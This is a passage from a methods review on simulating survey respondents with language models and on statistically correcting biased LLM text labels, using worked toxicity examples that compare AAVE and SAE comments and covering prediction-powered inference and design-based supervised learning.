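Party and age leave out most of what makes people differ, so some researchers add inferred or invented attitudes. Verasight, which has a commercial interest in the result, took demographic profiles from the US census and used regressions on about 15,000 interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, past vote, view of the economy and news habits. The predicted attitudes were off by 3.6 points on average, and the simulated people's final answers by 6.6. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

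Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tried to fix simulated people being too consistent across issues. Their opinions on unrelated topics, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Raising the temperature, asking for more diverse opinions or adding a life story lowers these correlations, but mainly by making the answers more random. Real people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides 8% of the time, while simulated people with these repairs, run on Qwen3.8-27B, switched 15% to 18% of the time. A researcher using them to study whether people change their minds would find about twice as much change as in real people.

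Their alternative gives each simulated person lasting traits drawn at random. These are a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values and a few issues on which the person departs from their party. People with less interest in politics depart from their party more often. When the simulated answers were about 90% as stable as real people's, the error in the correlations was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best other method and 1.10 between two samples of real people. Adding invented hobbies and daily routines did not have the same effect, so the gain didn't come from longer prompts.

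The method has clear limits. Bang and colleagues also adjusted the answers to match each party's real results, which a researcher won't have for a question nobody has asked. After that adjustment, simply asking GPT-6.1 Sol for more diverse opinions worked better than the method. In an experiment, Qwen's reactions to news stories were still about four times too strong.

### Building simulated people from interviews

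The most expensive profiles come from interviews with the people being simulated. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The current version of the study gives these transcripts to Claude Opus 5.5, which answers 150 questions from the General Social Survey as each person. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. The table also gives the difference in accuracy between the political groups that the model predicted best and worst.

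| Information about the person | Correct answers | Accuracy gap by ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 7.9 points |
| Interview | 69.4% | 6.9 points |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 5.2 points |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 5.2 points |

Always guessing the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, so the demographic traits added almost nothing. The interviews improved accuracy considerably, but on their own they were a poor way to make it equal across groups. They did not clearly narrow the accuracy gap by ideology, and they widened the gap by race by 1.8 points. Combining them with survey answers narrowed the gaps by ideology, education and income to about the size of the gaps in people's own consistency. The gap by religious attendance grew slightly.

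Participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total. A shorter interview might be enough, because accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript. But the remaining 20% came from throughout the two-hour interview, and a 24-minute interview might not cover the same material.

In five economic games with real monetary stakes, no simulation, including those based on interviews, predicted individual choices better than the sample average did. Park and colleagues also ran five experiments, in which the median simulated effect was 8.2 times too large when the simulations used demographic traits and 4.9 times too large when they used interviews and survey answers.

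### Training on survey answers

Training can change how a model uses a profile. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four open models on 3,229 Pew questions, with the real answers of 22 groups of Americans. For each question and group, training reduced

loss = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the share of the group that chose an option and q is the model's probability for it. This is the log loss of pretraining minus a constant, with survey shares in place of word frequencies. If 60% of a group says yes, a model that gives "yes" 70% has a loss of 0.02, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.31. The training therefore penalises a model for putting nearly everything on the most common answer.

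On Pew questions about new topics, the average distance from the real distributions fell by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompt for each model. (The abstract gives a reduction of up to 46%, but the averages in the results table don't show one that large.) Llama-3-70B's error fell from 0.138 to 0.094; sampling noise alone would give 0.031. The same model's error fell by 40% on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Predictions also improved for groups not in the training data, such as particular age groups.

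This is good evidence that training on survey data helps with new questions in the same country. Suh and colleagues tested only American surveys, and they leave open whether this training keeps working as opinions change.

Results from 12 countries are less encouraging. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) trained models on individual answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey and tested them on six other questions. The best model's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64% of the human figure to 50%. This share was 11% in Nigeria, compared with 70% to 87% in the richer Western countries. Raising the temperature to 1 left the overall share almost unchanged, at 51%.

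Training on individual answers may explain some of this, because a model can get more of them right by giving the most common answer. But Ziaei also trained a smaller model with a reward for matching the distribution, and its spread fell to 21%. All 12 countries were in the training data, so the study doesn't show how such a model would do in a new country.

### How to tell whether a repair has worked

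A repair can look successful because the answers were already in the model's training data. The safest test uses questions asked after the model's training ended. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tests 16 models on 250 such questions, taken from 25 polls by pollsters in nine countries in October and early November 2026.

**Group averages and group differences** both need checking, because similar errors in two groups can cancel when their averages are subtracted. In France, DeepSeek V4 Flash simulated a loneliness gap between younger and older adults of 0.93 points, close to the real 1.00. But both groups' averages were too low, at 4.34 instead of 5.05 for younger adults and 3.40 instead of 4.06 for older ones.

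**Relations between answers** can be wrong even when each answer looks plausible. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a workplace questionnaire as real Lithuanian employees. They tested seven indirect effects (one variable influencing another through a third) that were absent in the real data. Four of them were significant in the simulated data, so a researcher could have published any of these four as a finding about employees.

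Comparison with **a simple statistical baseline** shows whether the language model adds anything. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a Gaussian copula, a formula that generates artificial answers with roughly the same frequencies and correlations as a real sample. The copula was fitted to other employees' answers and scored 0.82 on their overall measure of similarity to human data, against 0.81 for the best language model and 0.89 for the same employees' real answers. In Park and colleagues' study, decision trees trained on other participants' answers reached 72.6%, almost the same as the simulation that used interviews and survey answers.

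Both baselines need human answers to the target questions, as does Chen and colleagues' lookup table. For a new question, a researcher can run the comparison on older questions and use a cruder baseline, such as each group's real answers to the most similar question in an earlier survey.

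## Correcting a study's estimates with human labels

Researchers can get an unbiased estimate from a biased model by having people also label some of the texts. The human labels show the model's average error in each group, which the researchers can subtract from the result. This correction leaves the model's individual labels as biased as before.

### A false finding at 93% accuracy

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether toxic comments are more common in AAVE than in SAE. The collection has 10,000 comments, and 10% of those in each dialect are toxic. A model labels all of them. It correctly flags 90% of the toxic comments in each dialect, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless SAE comments and 15% of the harmless AAVE ones.

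| | SAE | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Toxic comments | 800 | 200 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 720 | 180 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 360 | 270 |
| Share the model calls toxic | 13.5% | 22.5% |

The model labels 92.7% of the comments correctly, which most researchers would consider very good, yet its labels produce a 9-point gap that doesn't exist. The usual standard error of that gap is about 1 point, so a significance test would strongly support the false finding. Labelling more comments with the same model would only make the researcher more confident in that finding.

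If a model catches a share r of toxic texts and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, it reports

reported rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true rate. Since r is the same for both dialects here, the false gap is the 10-point difference in f times the share of harmless comments, which is 90%. A much worse model could have answered the question correctly. If it mislabelled 15% of all comments whatever the dialect, it would report 22% for both, so each rate would be badly wrong but the gap would be zero.

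*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows the same problem with a simulated drug trial, in which annotators labelled whether patients had suffered adverse events. The least accurate annotator made random errors, which pulled the estimated effect of the drug towards zero, to 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate, but one missed events mainly in the treatment group and produced an estimate of 0.37, while the other missed them in the control group and produced 1.43. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports another simulation, in which labels with 90% accuracy gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

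### Measuring the error and subtracting it

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, combines many model labels with a small number of human ones. For an average, the formula is

corrected rate = model's average over all texts + average of (human label − model label) over the hand-labelled texts

Suppose people label another 500 comments in each dialect, drawn at random from the same source as the 10,000, and the model labels these too. On average, the human labels will be 3.5 points lower than the model's for SAE and 12.5 points lower for AAVE. Adding these differences to 13.5% and 22.5% brings both rates back to 10%. Any single sample of 500 will miss by a point or two, and the standard error measures by how much:

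standard error = √[variance of (human − model) / n + variance of model labels / N]

Here n is the number of hand-labelled comments and N is the number with only model labels. For SAE the standard error is about 1.1 points. For AAVE it is √(0.129/500 + 0.174/2,000), or about 1.9 points. The 500 human labels alone would have given a standard error of 1.3 points, so for AAVE this correction is less precise than ignoring the model's labels.

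To avoid this loss, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the model's labels a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (model's average over the N texts − model's average over the n texts)

A weight of 1 is the full correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The most precise estimate of an average comes from

λ = covariance of human and model labels / [(1 + n/N) × variance of model labels]

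For AAVE, this weight is 0.0675 / (1.25 × 0.174), or about 0.31, and the standard error falls to 1.2 points. For SAE, the weight is about 0.62. The table gives each method's average result and, in brackets, its standard error in points.

| | SAE | AAVE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 13.5% (0.4) | 22.5% (0.9) | 9 (1.0) |
| Human labels alone | 10% (1.3) | 10% (1.3) | 0 (1.9) |
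| Full correction | 10% (1.1) | 10% (1.9) | 0 (2.2) |
| Weighted correction | 10% (0.9) | 10% (1.2) | 0 (1.5) |

The model's labels help much less with AAVE than with SAE. If ρ is the correlation between human and model labels, the weighted estimate is as precise as one from

n / [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)]

human labels. The correlation is 0.75 for SAE and 0.54 for AAVE, so the 500 human labels become worth about 1,050 for SAE but only 650 for AAVE. Having fewer AAVE comments explains little of this, since even 8,000 of them would raise the 650 only to about 690. Biased labels therefore add least where correction is most needed. Strictly speaking, the cost comes from errors that vary from comment to comment. If a model scored every AAVE comment exactly 12.5 points too high, a single human score would reveal the whole error.

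The researcher has to correct each dialect separately. Across all 10,000 comments, the model's rate is 5.3 points too high, and subtracting 5.3 from both rates would leave the false gap at 9 points. Another common method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, solves the formula for the reported rate:

p = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

Correcting with each dialect's own error rates gives 10% for both. Correcting with the overall rate of wrong flags, 7%, gives 7.8% for SAE and 18.7% for AAVE, which widens the false gap to almost 11 points. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar problem on platforms. If the model makes more mistakes on widely seen posts, error rates estimated from a convenience sample will be wrong for a measure that counts views.

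The choice of which comments to label by hand also affects precision. A simple random sample of 1,000 comments would contain about 200 in AAVE, and the weighted estimate of the gap would have a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 1.5 points for 500 comments from each dialect. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) bases this choice on the variance of the difference between the human label and λ times the model's label. This variance is larger for AAVE, so the most precise split would be about 440 SAE and 560 AAVE comments, though that is barely more precise than an even split.

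Prediction-powered inference does not require an accurate model, but the hand-labelled texts must come from the same population as the rest, or the researcher must be able to reweight them to match. The model must also be independent of the hand-labelled sample. If a researcher tries ten prompts on the 500 comments and keeps the one that agrees best with the raters, the measured error tends to be too small, so the researcher needs a separate set of labels for choosing the prompt.

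Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on scientific data rather than LLM labels. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the model's predictions and 449 without them. For a question about gene expression, the reduction was much smaller, from 900 labels to 764. In every application, the interval based on predictions alone did not contain the true value.

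### Design-based supervised learning

The method of Egami and colleagues, *design-based supervised learning*, is meant for regressions in which the label is the outcome. The researcher decides each text's chance of being hand-labelled, π, and then replaces every label with

pseudo-label = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

where g is the predicted label, Y is the human label, and R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not. A text without a human label keeps its prediction. Suppose the model wrongly flags four harmless comments, each with a one-in-four chance of hand-labelling, and a person labels one of them. That comment gets 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3, and the other three keep their 1s. The four pseudo-labels add up to zero, which is the correct number of toxic comments. A value of −3 makes no sense as a label for one comment, but the pseudo-labels are right on average, so the researcher can use them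 as the outcome in the regression.

In the full method, g is a second statistical model's prediction of the human label, based on the LLM's label and other information about the text. The researcher fits this model on one part of the hand-labelled data and applies it to another, so that it is never used on the texts it was fitted to. Even if g predicts the human label poorly, the estimates are still unbiased in large samples.

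The method requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of being hand-labelled. A researcher can deliberately include more AAVE comments because the formula adjusts for their higher chance of selection. Picking interesting comments by eye breaks the method because nobody knows each comment's chance of being picked. Checking only the comments the model flagged also breaks it, because toxic comments the model missed can never enter the sample.

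Egami and colleagues estimated how common each category was in 17 text datasets, using 100 human labels for each. On misinformation, the LLM was 78% accurate, but its estimate was off by 9 points and its 95% interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time. After correction with the human labels, the interval contained the true value 96% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxicity, the LLM was only 57% accurate and its estimate was off by 35 points. The correction removed this bias too, but adding the LLM's labels to the human ones barely reduced the typical error, from 5.0 points to 4.9.

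Neither correction helps the people whose comments the model mislabels. After the researcher corrects both rates to 10%, the 270 harmless AAVE comments are still labeled toxic. If a platform deletes whatever the model flags, harmless AAVE comments are still three times as likely to be deleted as harmless SAE ones.

### Later extensions

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that the same human labels can give a more precise corrected regression when researchers keep the model's probabilities instead of only its top label. This makes sense, because the top label doesn't show how close each comment was to the cutoff.

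Cai and colleagues extend the idea to LLM judges. Scoring 20 chatbots from human comparisons alone requires estimating 19 numbers. Their method removes order effects from the judges' preferences, finds a few patterns in what remains, and assumes that human preferences are a combination of those patterns. With three patterns, only three numbers need to be estimated. If the assumption is exactly right, the expected error in predicting human choices, beyond what is unavoidable, falls from about 19/(2n) to 3/(2n), where n is the number of human comparisons. If the assumption is wrong, part of the error remains no matter how many comparisons people make. The method therefore adjusts how much it relies on the judges according to how well they predict human choices.

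Fang and colleagues provide tutorials for ppi_py and dsl, two free packages that implement these corrections. The software that accompanies *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) helps researchers choose a sample size. But *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) notes that no formula predicts when either correction will beat collecting more expert labels. A small pilot that measures the correlation between human and model labels is probably the best guide.

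### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Baumann and colleagues tested how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using five to seven reasonable prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each, they compared the result from the model's labels with the result from human labels.

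When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for these two cases to get an overall rate of 31%. The smallest models reached 50%, barely better than the 53% for random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed the right difference, the estimated size was off by 41% on average.

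The 31% includes cases where the two results hardly differ, such as p = 0.04 with human labels and p = 0.06 with the model's, so it is not the chance that a study is badly wrong. Errors were most common near the 0.05 cutoff, and the models are old. However, error rates remained substantial far from the cutoff, and the study left out texts on which human annotators disagreed, so it may understate the problem for contested texts.

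Common signs that labels are trustworthy did not ensure correct conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% (an accuracy measure that combines missed cases and wrong flags) still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement among human annotators did not predict a lower error rate, and passing the test for replacing a rater did not guarantee reliable conclusions.

Researchers can also easily cheat by choosing the model and prompt that give the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. There were at least 90 combinations, so some false positives were bound to appear, but the figure was still 70% with only the seven best models. For 68% of the real differences, some combination produced a significant result in the opposite direction. A reader who sees only the final prompt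 can't tell how many combinations the researcher tried.

Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without any correction, left false positives at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no model reduced them to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning also reduced them considerably. *Confidence-driven inference*, a related correction, concentrates human labelling on texts where the model is probably wrong. It reduced false positives to about 5%. But these corrections missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mix of human and model labels.

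Part of that increase comes from using a margin of error that reflects the real uncertainty. In the 10,000-comment example, even the weighted correction would detect a real gap of 3 points only about half the time. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, 1,000 human labels without any model had the lowest overall error rate, about 20%. This does not necessarily contradict the result in *PPI++* that a weighted correction is never less precise than human labels alone, because that result is for large samples and Baumann and colleagues tested other corrections. Someone who can afford 1,000 human labels should first check whether those labels alone answer the question.

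### Correcting simulated participants

The same corrections work for simulated respondents, with a person's real answer in place of the human label. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) compare this *statistical calibration* with what they call heuristic validation, in which a researcher shows that simulated people match real ones in one study and then trusts the simulation in another.

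They argue that heuristic validation can't rule out systematic error, however good the match. In a regression with one explanatory variable Z, replacing real answers with simulated ones shifts the estimated slope by

Cov(Z, error) / Var(Z)

where the error is the simulated answer minus the real one. If Z is 1 for AAVE and 0 for SAE, the same formula gives the false gap of 9 points. The average error can be zero and the slope still wrong, for instance if a simulation makes Democrats slightly too generous and Republicans slightly too mean. Hullman and colleagues also cite a replication of 156 experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. That looks like strong validation, but the models also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human participants had shown none.

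Calibration removes such errors on average, but so far it has only slightly reduced the number of human participants needed. In a study by Broska and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions made the estimate at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. By the formula for averages, which is only a rough guide here, that implies a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and real decisions. Even an unlimited number of simulated decisions would then only match the precision of about 11,400 human ones. Two large surveys showed gains of up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues point out that people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, which limits how well any method can predict their answers. They also ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the bias would be just as satisfied with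 those answers alone.

Vaccination trials in Sweden and Ghana give little reason to expect more. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), models without pilot data from the trial misestimated vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a calibrated simulation based on four questions about vaccine attitudes helped as much as adding up to 15% more participants. A logistic regression on the same four questions, without a language model, came within 3 percentage points of that gain.

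Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, reports a larger improvement from another kind of calibration, which learns how human outcomes depend on the model's outputs and uses that relationship to convert the outputs into estimates of human outcomes. In data from experiments by the website Upworthy, the raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and calibration closed the gap. This method requires stronger assumptions than prediction-powered inference. The model's output has to capture every way the treatment affects human outcomes, and the relationship between the two has to be the same in the new experiment as in the data used for calibration. If a headline attracts clicks for a reason that the model's score doesn't reflect, the converted estimate can be wrong.

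### Prejudiced or unrepresentative raters

All these methods correct the model towards the raters, so in a study of who breaks a platform's rules, they can replace the model's prejudice with the raters'. Suppose the raters in the 10,000-comment example call 15% of the AAVE comments toxic, although only 10% break the platform's written rules. The corrected estimate will centre on 15%, with a gap of 5 points between the dialects. More labels from the same kind of rater will shrink the margin of error but won't remove the gap.

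*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to imperfect labels. Careless raters make a rare label look more common than it is, even if they aren't prejudiced. Having several raters label the same item can reveal carelessness, because careless raters disagree with each other. An error that all the raters share produces no disagreement, so detecting it requires an outside standard, such as trained annotators with a detailed rulebook or members of the group that the rating affects.

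A matched-pair test can check the raters for prejudice. If they rate the AAVE version of the same message as toxic 5 percentage points more often, prejudice alone would produce a corrected gap of about 5 points. The researcher shouldn't simply subtract the test result from the corrected gap, though, because raters may react differently to constructed pairs than to real comments.

An unrepresentative panel is easier to fix, as long as it includes some people from every relevant group, because researchers can reweight the ratings to match the target population. Suppose white raters would call 16% of the AAVE comments toxic and Black raters 8%. A panel that is 80% white and 20% Black would average 14.4%. If the target population has equal numbers of both, weighting the groups equally changes the estimate to 12%. This works only if the Black raters on the panel resemble Black people in the target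 population, and if there are few of them, the margin of error will be wide.

### What to record

Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models, prompts and statistical tests before seeing the results, and reporting every combination tried. They also recommend publishing both the human and the model labels, which lets other researchers redo the correction. A study that follows the steps described so far should record at least the following:

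| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether the study estimates a fact, a group's average judgment or its spread; whose judgment it is, or which rulebook applies |
| Raters | How many people, how the study recruited them, their relevant traits, their instructions, and how often they disagreed |
| Prompts | The exact wording of every prompt tried, including rejected ones; the temperature; how replies became labels |
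| Orders | The order of answers, options and criteria; the swap-flip rate and its direction |
| Model version | The full version name, the dates of the runs and the reasoning setting |
| Gaps by group | Matched-pair gaps; missed cases and wrong flags for each group; refusals for each group |
| Correction | How the study chose texts for hand-labelling and with what probabilities; the number per group; the method and any weight; estimates and standard errors before and after |
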